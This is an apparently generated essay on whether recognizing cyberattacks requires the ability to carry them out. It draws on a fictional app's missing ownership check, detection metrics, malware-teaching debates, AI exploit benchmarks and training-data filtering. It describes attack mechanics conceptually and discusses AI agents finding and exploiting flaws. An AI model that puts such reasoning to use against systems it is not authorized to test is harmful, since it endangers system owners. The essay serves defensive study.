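# Does Recognizing a Cyberattack Require the Ability to Carry One Out?

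## What counts as recognizing an attack and as being able to carry one out

In computer security, attackers look for ways to make a system do what its owner forbids. Defenders watch for such attempts, examine suspicious files, check code for faults, and investigate when something goes wrong. Both study the same systems and often the same faults, and people in the field have long argued about how much of an attacker's skill a defender needs. The question now matters in practice to developers of large language models (programs that learn to produce text and code from very large collections of writing), because a developer might want to build a model that helps defenders but has never learned to write attacks.

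The argument tends to go wrong because its key terms are ambiguous. "Recognizing an attack" covers several different tasks, and saying that someone "could carry out" an attack may mean only that she understands it, or that she could do it immediately against a company that is monitoring for attacks.

### One flaw and the words for it

Suppose a company runs Planner, a web application in which firms keep their projects. When a logged-in user presses the button to delete a project, the browser sends the server a request containing the project's identifier. The server checks that the sender is logged in but not that the project belongs to the sender's firm. So Ben, a customer at one firm, can delete a project that belongs to Ana, a customer at another.

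Planner is fictional, but real software has had the same kind of flaw. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents (language models that run commands and tools in a loop to finish a task) on 40 flaws for which organizations had paid the finders between $10 and $30,485. One of the 40 is a flaw of this kind in Lunary, a commercial platform for AI developers. A successful repair added one condition to one line, so that the code deletes a project only if it belongs to the user's organization.

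The missing check is a vulnerability. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, defines a vulnerability as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone violate an explicit or implicit security policy. The policy here may be implicit, since Planner's owners may never have written down that customers must not delete each other's work. CERT/CC also distinguishes a vulnerable product from a vulnerable instance of it. A firm that runs a private copy of Planner for its own staff has the same faulty code, but the copy contains no other firm's projects to delete.

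An exploit is software, or sometimes just an input, that uses a vulnerability to cause some effect. Ben's altered request is an exploit. If the effect is only to show that the flaw exists, security researchers call the exploit a proof of concept. For example, a tester who opens two Planner accounts of her own and uses one to delete the other's project proves the flaw without harming anyone. The person who reported the Lunary flaw did much the same, starting with two new accounts.

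Malware is software that adversaries use to compromise a system, and CERT/CC adds that not all of it involves exploits. For example, an email attachment could pose as a Planner import tool and copy the passwords stored in Ana's browser. Whoever receives those passwords can log in as Ana and delete her projects with the ordinary delete button, without exploiting Planner's missing check.

"Intrusion" is the loosest of these words. The standard account is still NIST's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, which Karen Scarfone and Peter Mell wrote for the US standards agency in 2007. NIST drafted a revision in 2012 but never finished it and has since retired the draft. The guide describes intrusion detection as monitoring a computer system or network for signs of incidents, which are violations or imminent threats of violation of security or acceptable-use policies. This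 covers authorized users who misuse their privileges, so having a valid account does not exclude Ben. It also covers accidents, such as a user mistyping an address and trying to connect to the wrong machine.

### Four recognition tasks

Planner's server logs the time, the account, the project's identifier and a success code for every deletion. The line for Ben's deletion looks like all the others because he had logged in, the command was legitimate, and the server carried it out. The only sign of the attack is that the account belongs to one firm and the project to another, which the log doesn't record. An analyst who can look up both firms will see this at once, but one who has only the log may never see it.

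Much of the job depends on local facts of this sort. For *Supporting intrusion detection work practice*, Goodall, Lutters and Komlodi (2009) interviewed eleven people who did intrusion detection, sat in on two user-group meetings, followed a specialist mailing list for a year and surveyed 54 analysts. They divide the work into monitoring, triage, analysis and response. In a composite day drawn from the interviews, an analyst dismisses an alert about a web-server attack because the targeted machine has no web server. He then works out that a mail server has been compromised, because it is sending files to a machine he has never seen and two hours are missing from its log. He looks up the attack in mailing-list archives and never has to reproduce it. The study describes what analysts do and does not test what skills they need, but it shows how much of detection consists of knowing one's own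 network. The first sign can even be a phone call from a user, which is probably how Planner's owners would learn about Ben.

Classifying a file is a narrower task, in which the defender decides whether an attachment is malicious or harmless. The defender doesn't need to know anything about Planner's code. It may be enough to notice that a supposed import tool reads the browser's password store, which it has no reason to do.

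Judging code means reading Planner's deletion function and deciding whether it is safe. Every line in it does what its programmer meant, but a condition is missing, so the reviewer needs an idea of what should be there. She might then report only that the function is unsafe, point to the flaw, or prove that it is there, and these are different standards of success. The "Detect" task in *BountyBench* uses the hardest one. The agent must submit a working exploit, which the evaluators run against the faulty software and against repaired versions. The submission normally counts if it succeeds on the faulty software and fails on at least one repaired version. (An exploit that breaks the system's general health checks also passes.) An agent that named the right line and explained the missing condition, but submitted no exploit, would score nothing. This grading is defensible because it filters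 out lucky guesses, but a low Detect score cannot show that an agent failed to notice the flaw.

Finally, recognizing an attack can mean explaining it. Ana wants to know who deleted her project, how the server allowed it, whether other projects are at risk, and what will prevent it from happening again. A good answer connects the log to the code. Explanation comes closest to carrying out the attack, because a correct account of what Ben did outlines how to do it.

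### How detectors work and how to score them

Automated detection mostly relies on two methods. Signature-based detection compares each event with stored patterns of known threats. It works very well on those threats but badly on others. In an example from NIST, a pattern that looks for an attachment named "freepics.exe" misses the same malware under the name "freepics2.exe". Anomaly-based detection builds a profile of normal activity over days or weeks, then flags large departures from it. It can catch an attack that nobody has described, but it also raises alarms at harmless events, such as a large monthly file transfer that didn't occur during the learning period. An attacker can also increase his activity so slowly that the profile comes to treat it as normal. On Planner, a signature could match a deletion script that was already in circulation, and an anomaly detector would flag an account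 that normally deletes two projects a year but deletes forty today. Either method could easily miss Ben if he deletes a single project by hand.

Both methods make two kinds of mistake. A false positive is an alarm about something harmless, and a false negative is an attack that raises no alarm. A true positive is an alarm about a real attack. Say that Planner's users delete 1,000 projects in a month, that 20 of these deletions are malicious, and that an anomaly detector raises 30 alarms:

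| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious deletions (20) | 15 true positives | 5 false negatives |
| Legitimate deletions (980) | 15 false positives | 965 true negatives |

Recall is the share of real attacks that the detector flags, here 15 of 20, or 75%. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, here 15 of 30, or 50%. The share of all events that the detector gets right is a nearly useless measure here, because a detector that never raises an alarm would be right about 980 of the 1,000 deletions, the same number as this one. Precision also depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks are among the events examined.

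Raising recall usually lowers precision, and vice versa. NIST observes that reducing either false alarms or missed attacks mostly increases the other, and that many organizations accept extra false alarms in order to miss less. They can do this only up to a point. One analyst interviewed by Goodall and colleagues switched on every signature in Snort, a widely used open-source detector, and had two and a half million alerts within a couple of hours. Other analysts remove many signatures and accept that they will miss some attacks. So a claim that some skill "improves detection" should report both recall and precision, because anyone can raise recall by flagging more.

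### Three senses of "able to carry it out"

The weakest sense of being able to carry out an attack is knowing how it works. Someone who understands that Planner's server never compares the project's owner with the sender has this knowledge, even if she has never used the application. The middle sense is building an attack that works, at least on a test copy. The strongest is running it against a live target whose owners are trying to prevent it. Building and running an attack can together be called "production."

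For Planner, building the attack is very easy once the flaw is known. Running it is harder, because Ben needs the identifier of Ana's project, and Zhang and colleagues point out that in the Lunary case an attacker could not obtain the identifier without some further exploit. Their "Exploit" task therefore gives the agent the identifier, along with a login and a description of the flaw. Success on this task shows that the agent can build the attack, but not whether it could have harmed a stranger. With other flaws, building the attack is the hard step. Many programs crash when they receive a malformed file. Causing the crash may take minutes, but turning it into control of the machine can take an expert weeks or prove impossible.

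Running an attack also involves work that has little to do with exploits, and a person can be good at that work but very bad at writing exploits. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with an automated filter for dangerous requests. According to The Hacker News (2026), the filter covers exploit development as well as reconnaissance, discovery and lateral movement, which means getting from one compromised machine to the next.

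The three senses also do not form a hierarchy. Goodall and colleagues noted in 2009 that attacks had become more sophisticated while the expertise needed to launch them had fallen, since people can use tools that others wrote. Someone with a downloaded tool and a careless target may run an attack without being able to build it or even explain how it works.

Explanation is a special case because anyone who correctly explains Ben's deletion knows, more or less by definition, how it works. Nobody seriously disputes that. The dispute is about whether recognizing an attack requires being able to build and run one.

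### Four claims that sound alike

The strongest claim, that recognizing an attack logically requires the ability to carry one out, is false as a general rule. In the Planner example, a short database query that lists every deletion in which the account and the project belong to different firms would catch Ben, and the query cannot attack anything. One could reply that the skill has only moved to whoever wrote the query. But that person needed to know which deletions the policy forbids. She did not need to have built an exploit, and might not even have known that the check was missing. Some recognition tasks may still require the ability to carry out an attack, so each has to be examined separately.

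A second claim is that greater skill at carrying out attacks makes people or models better at recognizing them. This is somewhat plausible for Planner, because a reviewer who has spent time altering requests by hand will probably think to ask what happens when the identifier is someone else's. One could test the claim by giving otherwise similar people or models different amounts of offensive training and comparing their recall and precision on the same recognition task.

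The two skills may occur together without one depending on the other, because general programming ability would raise both. Their occurring together therefore doesn't settle the matter, though people often cite it as if it did. An agent can also be much better at one related skill than another. In *BountyBench*, OpenAI's Codex tool with the o3-high model repaired 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5% of them. Both figures come from 2025, and newer agents are much stronger. Repair is not strictly recognition either, though it does require understanding the fault. More recently, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, as better than its predecessor at identifying vulnerabilities but substantially behind the company's Mythos 5 model at exploiting them.

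There is good evidence for the last claim, that people and models learn both skills from the same material. The analysts in the 2009 study read Bugtraq daily. This mailing list was, by its own description, for detailed discussion of vulnerabilities: "what they are, how to exploit them, and how to fix them". The training data of security models contains the same mixture. *RedSage* (2026), which presents a language model for general cybersecurity work, describes a curated core of 28,637 documents that combines established security frameworks with penetration-testing write-ups (accounts of authorized break-ins), hacking techniques and sample payloads. The claim could be true even if the ability to produce attacks contributes nothing to recognizing them. In that case, removing the shared material would still damage both skills.

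### Why the question matters for language models

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text that its developers choose. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering that text, lists several leading developers that have publicly mentioned removing harmful content at this stage, and reports that a model trained on filtered text resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing material afterwards. Exploit code is an obvious candidate for removal. If recognizing attacks depends on being able to build them, removing exploit code would deprive defenders of the help they want from the model. If the two abilities are merely learned from the same sources, the effect depends largely on how finely a developer can separate them. Anthropic has already tried gentler measures. It said in April 2026 that while training Claude Opus 4.7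 it had experimented with ways to "differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, and Quartz (2026) reported that the company deliberately gave Opus 5 no cyber-focused training. Opus 5's cyber performance rose anyway, as a by-product of general improvement.

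## Three answers and what each predicts

In 2003 the University of Calgary announced a course in which about sixteen fourth-year students would write viruses, worms and other malware under strict laboratory rules. John Aycock, who was to teach it, believed that people whose job is to stop viruses should be able to write one. Antivirus companies objected, and more than 160 people in the industry signed a public letter against the course. When a similar class at Sonoma State University made the news in 2008, Richard Ford and William Allen (2008), in *Malware teaching considered harmful?*, took a position between the two sides. They taught a malware course at the Florida Institute of Technology in which nobody wrote malware, and they thought that a defender must understand viruses but need not have written one.

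The antivirus companies saw attacking and defending as separate skills. Aycock thought defenders need practice at attacking. Ford and Allen thought understanding attacks is enough. These are still the three main answers, and people now give them about language models as well as students.

### Separate skills

Jan Hruska, who ran the antivirus company Sophos, said that people who had written viruses need not apply for a job there. His reason, quoted in IT World Canada, was that the skills behind good antivirus software are "far removed from those needed to write a virus". According to eWeek's *Virus Writing Course Stirs Controversy*, two associations of antivirus professionals likewise saw "no reason to actually write malware to become an expert in the field", since students could dissect the many viruses already on the internet. But the associations accepted writing harmless programs that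 show how an infection gets into a machine, so they did not oppose learning how attacks work, and their disagreement with Aycock was narrower than the tone suggested.

Marcus Ranum, a designer of early firewalls, also argued that time spent learning exploits would be better spent learning to design secure systems. In a passage that Isaac Dawson (2005) posted to the Dailydave security mailing list, Ranum warned that knowledge of particular exploits will "go stale" once everyone has repaired the flaws they use. This is a good argument against memorizing individual exploits, but a weaker one against learning families of flaws. Programmers have been forgetting ownership checks like the one missing from Planner for decades, and will probably continue to.

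Adam Shostack, who worked on security at Microsoft, objects to the common advice to "think like an attacker". In *Think Like An Attacker?* he complains that "most people have no clue how to do it", because they don't know what matters to an attacker or how an attacker spends the day. In *"Think Like an Attacker" is an opt-in mistake* he says that defenders should still pay attention to what real attackers do, but that they don't need to "walk a mile in their shoes".

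The most general argument for separate skills comes from what a detector has to learn. Take the email attachment that poses as a Planner import tool. A program that classifies attachments only has to estimate how likely each one is to be malicious, and Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on evidence) shows what that requires:

P(malicious | file) / P(harmless | file) = [P(file | malicious) / P(file | harmless)] × [P(malicious) / P(harmless)]

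The left side is the odds that this file is malicious. The last ratio is the base rate, expressed as odds. The middle ratio compares how often such a file turns up among malicious files and among harmless ones. Anything equally common in both groups, such as menus, installers and code for reading spreadsheets, mostly drops out of this ratio. Detection therefore requires knowing only what separates the groups, for example that import tools rarely open the browser's password store. Someone building the malicious file must also get everything else right, since one wrong instruction can stop the program from running. Judging is often easier than making for other reasons too, though how far that holds in security is a separate question.

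The filter in *Deep Ignorance* is a detector of this kind, although its subject is biology. It first selects documents that contain at least two suspicious terms from a keyword list. A small classifier then estimates the probability that each one is hazardous, and the researchers drop those above a threshold. The classifier could not write a paragraph about a pathogen, let alone make a pathogen. But it was trained on thousands of labelled documents, including expert-chosen examples of the material the researchers wanted to remove. The same is true of most malware classifiers. They show that a detector does not need the ability to produce attacks, but not that it can work without having seen examples of them.

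Judging code is a harder case, because a missing check leaves no suspicious feature to notice. Even here, Näf and Basin's *Two Approaches to an Information Security Laboratory* offers some support for separate skills. Many security courses have teams attack each other's systems, but in their course at ETH Zurich, teams reviewed each other's systems with full access to the code and design documents. They argue that many faults are easier to spot from the inside, such as lax file permissions, or errors that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order. Reviewers can also report a weakness that nobody can exploit yet, such as an encryption key that is too short but would still take special hardware to break. Näf and Basin did not measure how many faults each kind of course taught students to find, and their reviewers were free to try exploits. They suggest that a course could use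 both methods, with the attacks first.

### Practice needed

Aycock made a stronger and a weaker version of his case. In the university's announcement, which Virus Bulletin's *School without thought* (2003) quoted with some contempt, he called being able to write a virus "a necessary step in stopping viruses". Elsewhere he said only that defenders need to know how malware works and how its creator thinks. Ford and Allen would have agreed with most of that.

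George Ledin, who taught the Sonoma State class, is the most committed defender of the stronger claim. He wrote in *Communications of the ACM* (2005) that computer science students should learn to recognize, analyse, disable and remove malware, and that to do so they must study circulating viruses and "program their own". He compared programming to field training for police officers and clinical experience for surgeons. Six years later, he wrote more bluntly in his second column there that "understanding is achieved only by doing."

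That slogan is too strong, since people understand plenty of things they have never done. His second column contains a better argument. Students of sorting algorithms analyse the known methods, implement them and try to invent better ones, so the field has a theory of sorting. Ledin said malware had no such theory, and that defenders could therefore only react. He proposed that teachers read a large sample of historical malware, generalize from it, test the generalizations by writing variants, and then invent new kinds of malware to foresee what attackers will do.

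The argument is about what an attacker can change. Suppose a defender has three copies of the fake import tool. All three have similar file names, arrive with similar emails and send the stolen passwords to the same server. From the samples alone, each of these features would seem to be a good sign of the attack. Someone who had built such a tool would know that an attacker can change all of them in a few minutes, but that the tool cannot steal saved passwords without accessing them. On Ledin's view, a defender who has never built an attack tool will keep relying on the wrong signs.

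InternetNews' *Malware How-to's Part of Computer Science Class* quotes Telafici, a critic of Ledin, who replied that getting around an antivirus program's signatures proves only "something that is a given". He was right that nobody needed another demonstration. But knowing that signatures fail in general doesn't tell a defender which sign of malware to use instead, so his reply doesn't answer the stronger part of Ledin's argument.

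Michael Kranch, who taught at the United States Military Academy, defends a milder position. In *Why You Should Start with the Offense* (2019), he compared offensive and defensive courses, textbooks and exercises against published lists of core security concepts. By his classification, both cover most of the same concepts. He still wants to teach offence first, even to future defenders, because he thinks it motivates students, accustoms them to failure and gives them a "security mindset", the habit of asking how a system could be made to fail. *Why we should teach Offensive Cybersecurity (Hacking), First*, an earlier version of the argument, describes students who had learned only defence. They responded to a break-in by blocking one address and killing one process, then did the same when the attacker came back another way.

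Kranch quotes the security researcher John Lambert: "Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs." Planner's administrators might keep a list of servers and check that each has the latest updates. An attacker would notice that a support worker's laptop stores a password for the backup server, which holds a copy of every customer's projects. The attacker could use this route even if every server on the list were up to date.

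It is a fair criticism of how many organizations work, but a defender can draw the same graph without ever having broken into anything. The security writer Bruce Schneier, Kranch's source for the security mindset, makes this point in the passage Kranch quotes: "You don't have to exploit the vulnerabilities you find". Kranch did not test whether students who start with offence later detect more attacks, which is a question for the course experiments.

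Others care less about training than about proof. A reviewer who reports Planner's missing check could be mistaken, because another component in front of the server might already compare the two firms. Sending the altered request to a test copy shows whether the flaw is real. Schneier and Barath Raghavan, in *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), want developers to routinely have AI agents try exploits against a real system "until the false positives have been weeded out". The Detect task in *BountyBench* applies the same standard.

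This is mainly an argument about precision. It gives no reason to think that the person or model that first suspected the flaw needed to be able to exploit it. Schneier and Raghavan also accept that some flaws are easy to find in code but hard to verify in practice, especially in cloud platforms where thousands of services interact. A team on such a platform that acted only on flaws it had managed to exploit would leave some real ones unfixed.

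Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, extend the case to AI. Tailored attacks used to need scarce experts, so attackers saved them for valuable targets. Agents could make such attacks cheap enough to try on thousands of systems, and could change methods when blocked or behave like ordinary logged-in users, as Ben did. They argue that defensive tools can find flaws but are poor at predicting how attacks will happen, so defenders need agents that attack. They would train these agents in isolated replicas of real systems, where an exploit either works or fails, which gives a clear training signal.

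Their last proposal complicates the claim in their title. The attacking agents would stay in the isolated environment, and what they learned would go into separate agents that only detect attacks, find their causes and repair the damage. Developers could then release the defensive agents safely. Zhuo and colleagues did not build such a pair, but if it worked, the released agent would recognize attacks without being able to carry them out, while another system in the same organization could. So their argument supports the claim that somebody on the defending side must be able to attack, but not that every detector must.

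### Understanding is enough

Ford and Allen thought the argument for writing viruses rested on a bad analogy. They called it "nonsense" to say that preventing an action requires having engaged in it. They wrote of viruses that "One needs to understand them", but denied that this requires writing them. Their students had to know assembly language (the low-level instructions that a processor runs) because some properties of malware make no sense without it. The students built a harmless program that intercepts the operating system's own functions to learn how malware hides, and used simulations to study how it spreads.

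Ford and Allen reported good examination results and no incidents, but they had no comparison group and knew of no real study of how well any method of teaching malware works. They conceded that writing live malware probably has some educational benefit, because it excites students.

One objection to virus-writing classes was that they make it easier for students to write viruses later. Ford and Allen considered this the weakest objection, since it applies equally to any class in the underlying skills, which a strong low-level programmer should have anyway. They also made their own students promise not to write malware, a promise that matters only if the students could break it. So their view that understanding is enough can mean that defenders don't need to practice writing attacks, but it also implies that many good defenders could write one if they tried.

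The same view appears in debates about filtering training data. Zhuo and colleagues share it, although they want defenders to build attacking agents. They argue that removing exploit code from a model's training data will not stop the model from attacking, because many attacks depend on "the ability to reason about systems, infer vulnerabilities, and construct novel attack logic". A model with tools can also look things up. On this account, an exploit is largely something a capable reasoner works out, which is plainly correct for Planner's missing check.

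*Deep Ignorance* gives a reason to doubt that this holds everywhere. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suspect that filtering works well against precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and poorly against general tendencies such as toxicity. Earlier researchers had suggested that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it, which O'Brien, Casper and colleagues think is true of the tendencies but not the knowledge. Their own evidence is about biology, and they did not test exploits, which seem to involve both. Exploiting the missing ownership check takes ordinary reasoning. Turning a crash into control of a machine may depend on details of particular processors and operating systems, and a filter might remove much of that.

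Their filtered models could still use hazardous information when it was given to them. The authors suggest that a company could let only trusted users connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive material. A defender could then give the model the relevant documents and ask about an attack it had never learned. But an attacker with a copy of the model and the same documents could do the same.

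Schneier comes close to stating the whole view for AI, though he is not writing about training data. In *On Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing* (April 2026), he discusses an Anthropic model that finds flaws and turns them into exploits without human help. He notes that the security company Aisle found the same flaws with older, cheaper, public models. He says that finding a flaw in order to fix it is "easier for an AI than finding plus exploiting", and that this advantage for defenders is "likely to shrink" as stronger models reach the public.

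His remark should not be read as claiming more than that. In another post about the same model, he says that "finding and exploiting is easier than finding and fixing". The two remarks are compatible if "fixing" includes installing repairs on real systems, many of which nobody can or will update. That work has no bearing on whether recognizing an attack requires the ability to carry one out.

This view may be able to explain any result. If a model recognizes attacks but can't build them, a supporter can say it isn't capable enough yet, and if it can build them, that understanding was sufficient. To be worth testing, the view has to predict that the ability to exploit grows with general ability even when developers don't train for it. Opus 5's cyber performance rose without cyber-focused training, which fits this prediction, but the model's training text may well have contained plenty of exploit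 code.

### Where the answers disagree

A classifier that catches copies of known malware is compatible with all three answers, because not even Ledin denied that a signature can match a virus somebody has already seen. The answers predict different results when the attack is new, when the attacker changes it in response to the detector, or when a developer has removed the relevant examples from training. Few of the people above said what result would change their minds, so most of these predictions are inferences from their arguments.

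| Test | Separate skills | Practice needed | Understanding is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | They do well even on new families of malware | They do well on familiar samples and badly on new ones | They do well until surface signs stop tracking what the file does |
| Anomaly detectors | They catch new attacks with no knowledge of attacks | They cannot tell attacks from harmless oddities | They work if someone who understands the system interprets the alarms |
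| Human studies | Attacking experience adds little once general skill is equal | People who have attacked catch more, without more false alarms | Learning how attacks work helps, and building them adds little |
| Model benchmarks | Recognition and exploitation can improve independently | Training in exploitation improves recognition | Recognition comes first, and exploitation follows as general ability grows |
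| Confirmation of findings | Careful review can sort real flaws from false ones | Only a working exploit sorts them reliably | A correct account of the mechanism usually sorts them, with exploits for unclear cases |
| Adaptive attackers | Fresh examples are enough to restore a detector | Detectors keep failing unless defenders attack them first | Detectors that track the mechanism last longer than those that track surface signs |
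| Hidden code | Reviewers find it by comparing the code with what it should do | Reviewers who have hidden code themselves find much more | Reviewers find it if they understand both the program and the trick |
| Explanations | People can explain an attack well and still be unable to build it | Good explanations come mostly from people who can build the attack | A capable reader can often rebuild the attack from a good explanation |
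| Filtered models | They still recognize attacks if they get labelled examples | They lose recognition along with production | They still recognize attacks if they keep the general principles, and may work out some exploits |

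## When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

Hruska, the head of Sophos, could easily defend his refusal to hire virus writers if judging something were always easier than making it. People tend to assume that it is, since most of them can hear a wrong note without being able to play the piano. Researchers who study language models use the term "generation-verification gap" for how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them. But the gap has several causes, and not all of them apply to security.

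*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) sorts the gaps between checking and producing that other researchers have reported into computational, factual and aesthetic ones. The aesthetic gap (recognizing great prose without being able to write any) matters little here, because an attack's success does not depend on what anyone thinks of its style. The computational and factual gaps matter a good deal, as does a statistical argument that the paper treats as part of the factual case, although it applies more widely.

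### Why judging can be easier

Checking sometimes takes less computation than producing. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051 may take a couple of dozen divisions, but checking that 83 and 97 work takes one multiplication. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, and NP is the class of problems for which it can check a proposed solution in such a time. Most experts think some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved it, so Davidson and colleagues overstate the case when they call producing "provably harder" for many such problems.

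The computational gap is also smaller than it looks. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) points out that anyone who can check solutions can also produce them by proposing candidates and testing each one until something passes, so the gap is only the computation needed for the search. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) shows that the search can take quite little computation when a checker works step by step. It proves that a learned checker, which judges each new step of an argument given that the earlier steps are right, can turn a weak generator into one very likely to produce correct arguments. This should worry a developer who wants a model that recognizes attacks but can't build them. If the model could reliably tell a nearly working exploit from a hopeless one, someone with enough computing time could use it to search for a working one.

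The statistical reason lies behind the earlier point that a classifier only has to learn what separates malicious attachments from harmless ones. In symbols, it needs p(label | file). A program that imitates the whole population of attachments needs the joint distribution, which is a larger thing:

p(file, label) = p(label | file) × p(file)

If 20 yes-or-no features describe each file, there are 1,048,576 possible combinations. The distribution p(file) has to assign a probability to each, but the classifier does not have to learn these probabilities.

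This is a good reason to expect that classifiers will take fewer resources to train than generative models. It is a weaker reason to expect that defending is easier than attacking, because an attacker needs only one file that works and doesn't have to imitate the population of malicious files. The argument fits language models better, since they learn by predicting entire texts.

Checking a fact can be easier than producing it because recognizing something is often easier than recalling it. Many people who can't name the capital of Australia would pick Canberra from a list. A language model judging a claim usually has to choose only between "true" and "false", but to recall a fact it must get a whole sequence of words right, and it can go wrong at each one. In security, a model might recognize the description of a known attack technique but be unable to recall the details that make it work.

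### How large the factual gap is

Davidson and colleagues tested the factual gap with 150 invented facts, for example that a nonexistent substance cures a nonexistent disease, so that they could control exactly what each model had seen. They wrote ten differently worded sentences for each fact and trained eight open models on those sentences alone. They then asked each model to name the cure, confirm the right cure, and reject a wrong one.

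All eight models learned to judge the invented facts before they could produce them. For a while, a model could be well above chance at judging and close to zero at producing. More training usually closed the gap, though never for one of the smallest models. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented ones collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and levelled off.

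After training on a new cure for the same disease, the models named the new cure, but when asked about each cure, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. Davidson and colleagues call this a "multi-verse" state. Security facts change often, so a model that has learned of a repair might still confirm that an obsolete version of a program is safe.

Commercial models showed similar gaps. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right about half the time. When asked to check proposed scores, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If two people disagree about a score and ask the model to check both versions, it will accept only the right one about 70% of the time and only the wrong one about 2.4% of the time. In the remaining cases, it will accept both or neither. Making the models reason for longer did not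 close the gap.

The experiments suggest that judging a fact takes some exposure to it, but less than producing it does. So a filter that removes most exploit code from a model's training data might leave the model able to recognize techniques it can't reproduce, while a nearly perfect filter might remove both abilities. These are guesses, because the invented facts were single statements taught to models that had already finished pretraining. An exploit is a long procedure in which every step has to be right, which probably widens the gap between recognizing one and producing it. But a capable model can work out some of the steps without having seen them.

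Models also tend to judge reasoning better than they produce it. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested three models on checking their own solutions to hard mathematics problems, one step at a time. Each model agreed with human graders on a larger share of the steps than it had got right. A model that approved every step would have agreed with the graders only on the steps it got right, so the models must have caught some of their own errors, though this doesn't show that they were good at it.

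### Where producing is easier

Producing is not always harder than checking. *The Generation-Recognition Asymmetry* (Peyrichou, 2026) examines formal grammars, sets of rules that determine, for example, which texts count as valid programs. Producing some valid text is trivial, because one can apply the rules at random until the text is complete. Recognizing whether a given text is valid can be much harder, and for the most expressive grammars no program can always do it. But producing a text that must also meet other requirements, such as having a particular meaning, can be as hard as recognition or harder. Peyrichou attributes this to the fact that a producer may be free to choose an easy task, while a recognizer has to deal with whatever text it receives.

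Attackers can be in either position. Ben needs a request that works on Planner, so Planner's code limits what he can send. Someone who wants to write any virus at all has almost complete freedom.

*Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987) gives the classic proof that checking is not always easier than producing. It defines a virus as a program that can infect others, meaning that it changes them so that they contain a copy of it. The copy need not be identical. Suppose a perfect detector, D, could read any program and correctly determine whether it is a virus. Someone could then write a program, C, that contains D and runs it on C itself. C does nothing if D classifies it as a virus, and infects another program if D classifies it as harmless. Either way D is wrong about C, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

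A detector that watches what programs do, instead of reading them, runs into the same problem. Cohen notes that a compiler (a program that translates source code into a runnable program) counts as a virus under his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so the detector would have to read the input to recognize the danger, which is again detecting a virus by its appearance.

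Writing viruses, by contrast, was easy. Cohen's first virus took eight hours of expert work, and a novice on another type of computer wrote a prototype in 20 hours without help.

This proof shows that no detector can be right about every possible program. It does not show that virus detection is hopeless, though people sometimes cite it that way. A detector could still be right about nearly all the programs people receive, or catch every virus if it also raised some false alarms. Cohen wrote that for any particular virus, some scheme can detect it, and that for any particular scheme, some virus can get around it. He thought defenders might have to accept both missed viruses and false alarms. The computer scientist David Evans likewise writes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (2017).

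The proof does not support Ledin either, because the limit applies whether or not the defender knows how to attack. The program C would defeat both a detector written by the world's best virus writer and one written by someone who had never written a virus.

### When good producers are poor judges

A model's skill at answering questions only roughly predicts its skill at judging answers, which suggests that judging is not simply an easier version of producing. *UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had several models answer 500 very hard exam questions and judge one another's answers. OpenAI's o3 answered fewer questions correctly than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro but was better at judging answers when both received a simple prompt. Models also tended to overrate answers from their own developer's models.

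Their results also show how misleading it can be to compare scores for answering and judging. They report that o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly and judged answers correctly 65% of the time. These percentages aren't on the same scale, because random guessing would get half the judgements right but almost none of the answers. In their test of more elaborate judging methods, the published figures imply that about 65 of the 500 answers were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have been right 87% of the time. Their best judge, which combined two models, was right 85.4% of the time, and only 40% of the answers it approved were correct.

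For one programming task, models did better at producing than at judging. A test oracle is the part of a software test that states the expected result. Konstantinou, Degiovanni and Papadakis (2024), in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?*, had four models write oracles for 24 Java projects and judge existing ones. The models were more accurate at writing oracles, by up to 13.29% on average. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the writing task used only correct code and accepted any oracle that passed, even a trivial one, while the judging task included faulty code and faulty oracles.

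Their figures for faulty code are more worrying for a defender. With the most context they gave it, DeepSeek V3 accepted a correct oracle 55% of the time when the code was correct, but only 39% when the code contained a bug. The models seem to have treated what the code did as what it was supposed to do. A reviewer who makes this mistake will miss Planner's missing ownership check, because the deletion function does what its code specifies. All four models are old, and newer ones may well do better.

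Judging one candidate also differs from listing all the acceptable ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a short list of words and a rule, such as having a double letter. The researchers scored the answers by F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. As the models grew from 3 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), F1 rose from 0.60 to 0.77 for judging single words. For listing every word that fit, it rose from 0.26 to 0.48. Yet the same models could write the rule as a short program with an F1 of about 0.99. On programming problems, models that were good at judging solutions wrote test suites that accepted only 19% to 42% of correct solutions.

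When Chen and colleagues planted errors in the lists, models noticed a wrong extra item six to seven times as often as a missing one. This makes sense, since a missing item leaves nothing in the list to notice. The models in these tests answered immediately. Letting GPT-5.1 reason first nearly removed the gap when there was a short rule to apply, but didn't improve its test suites.

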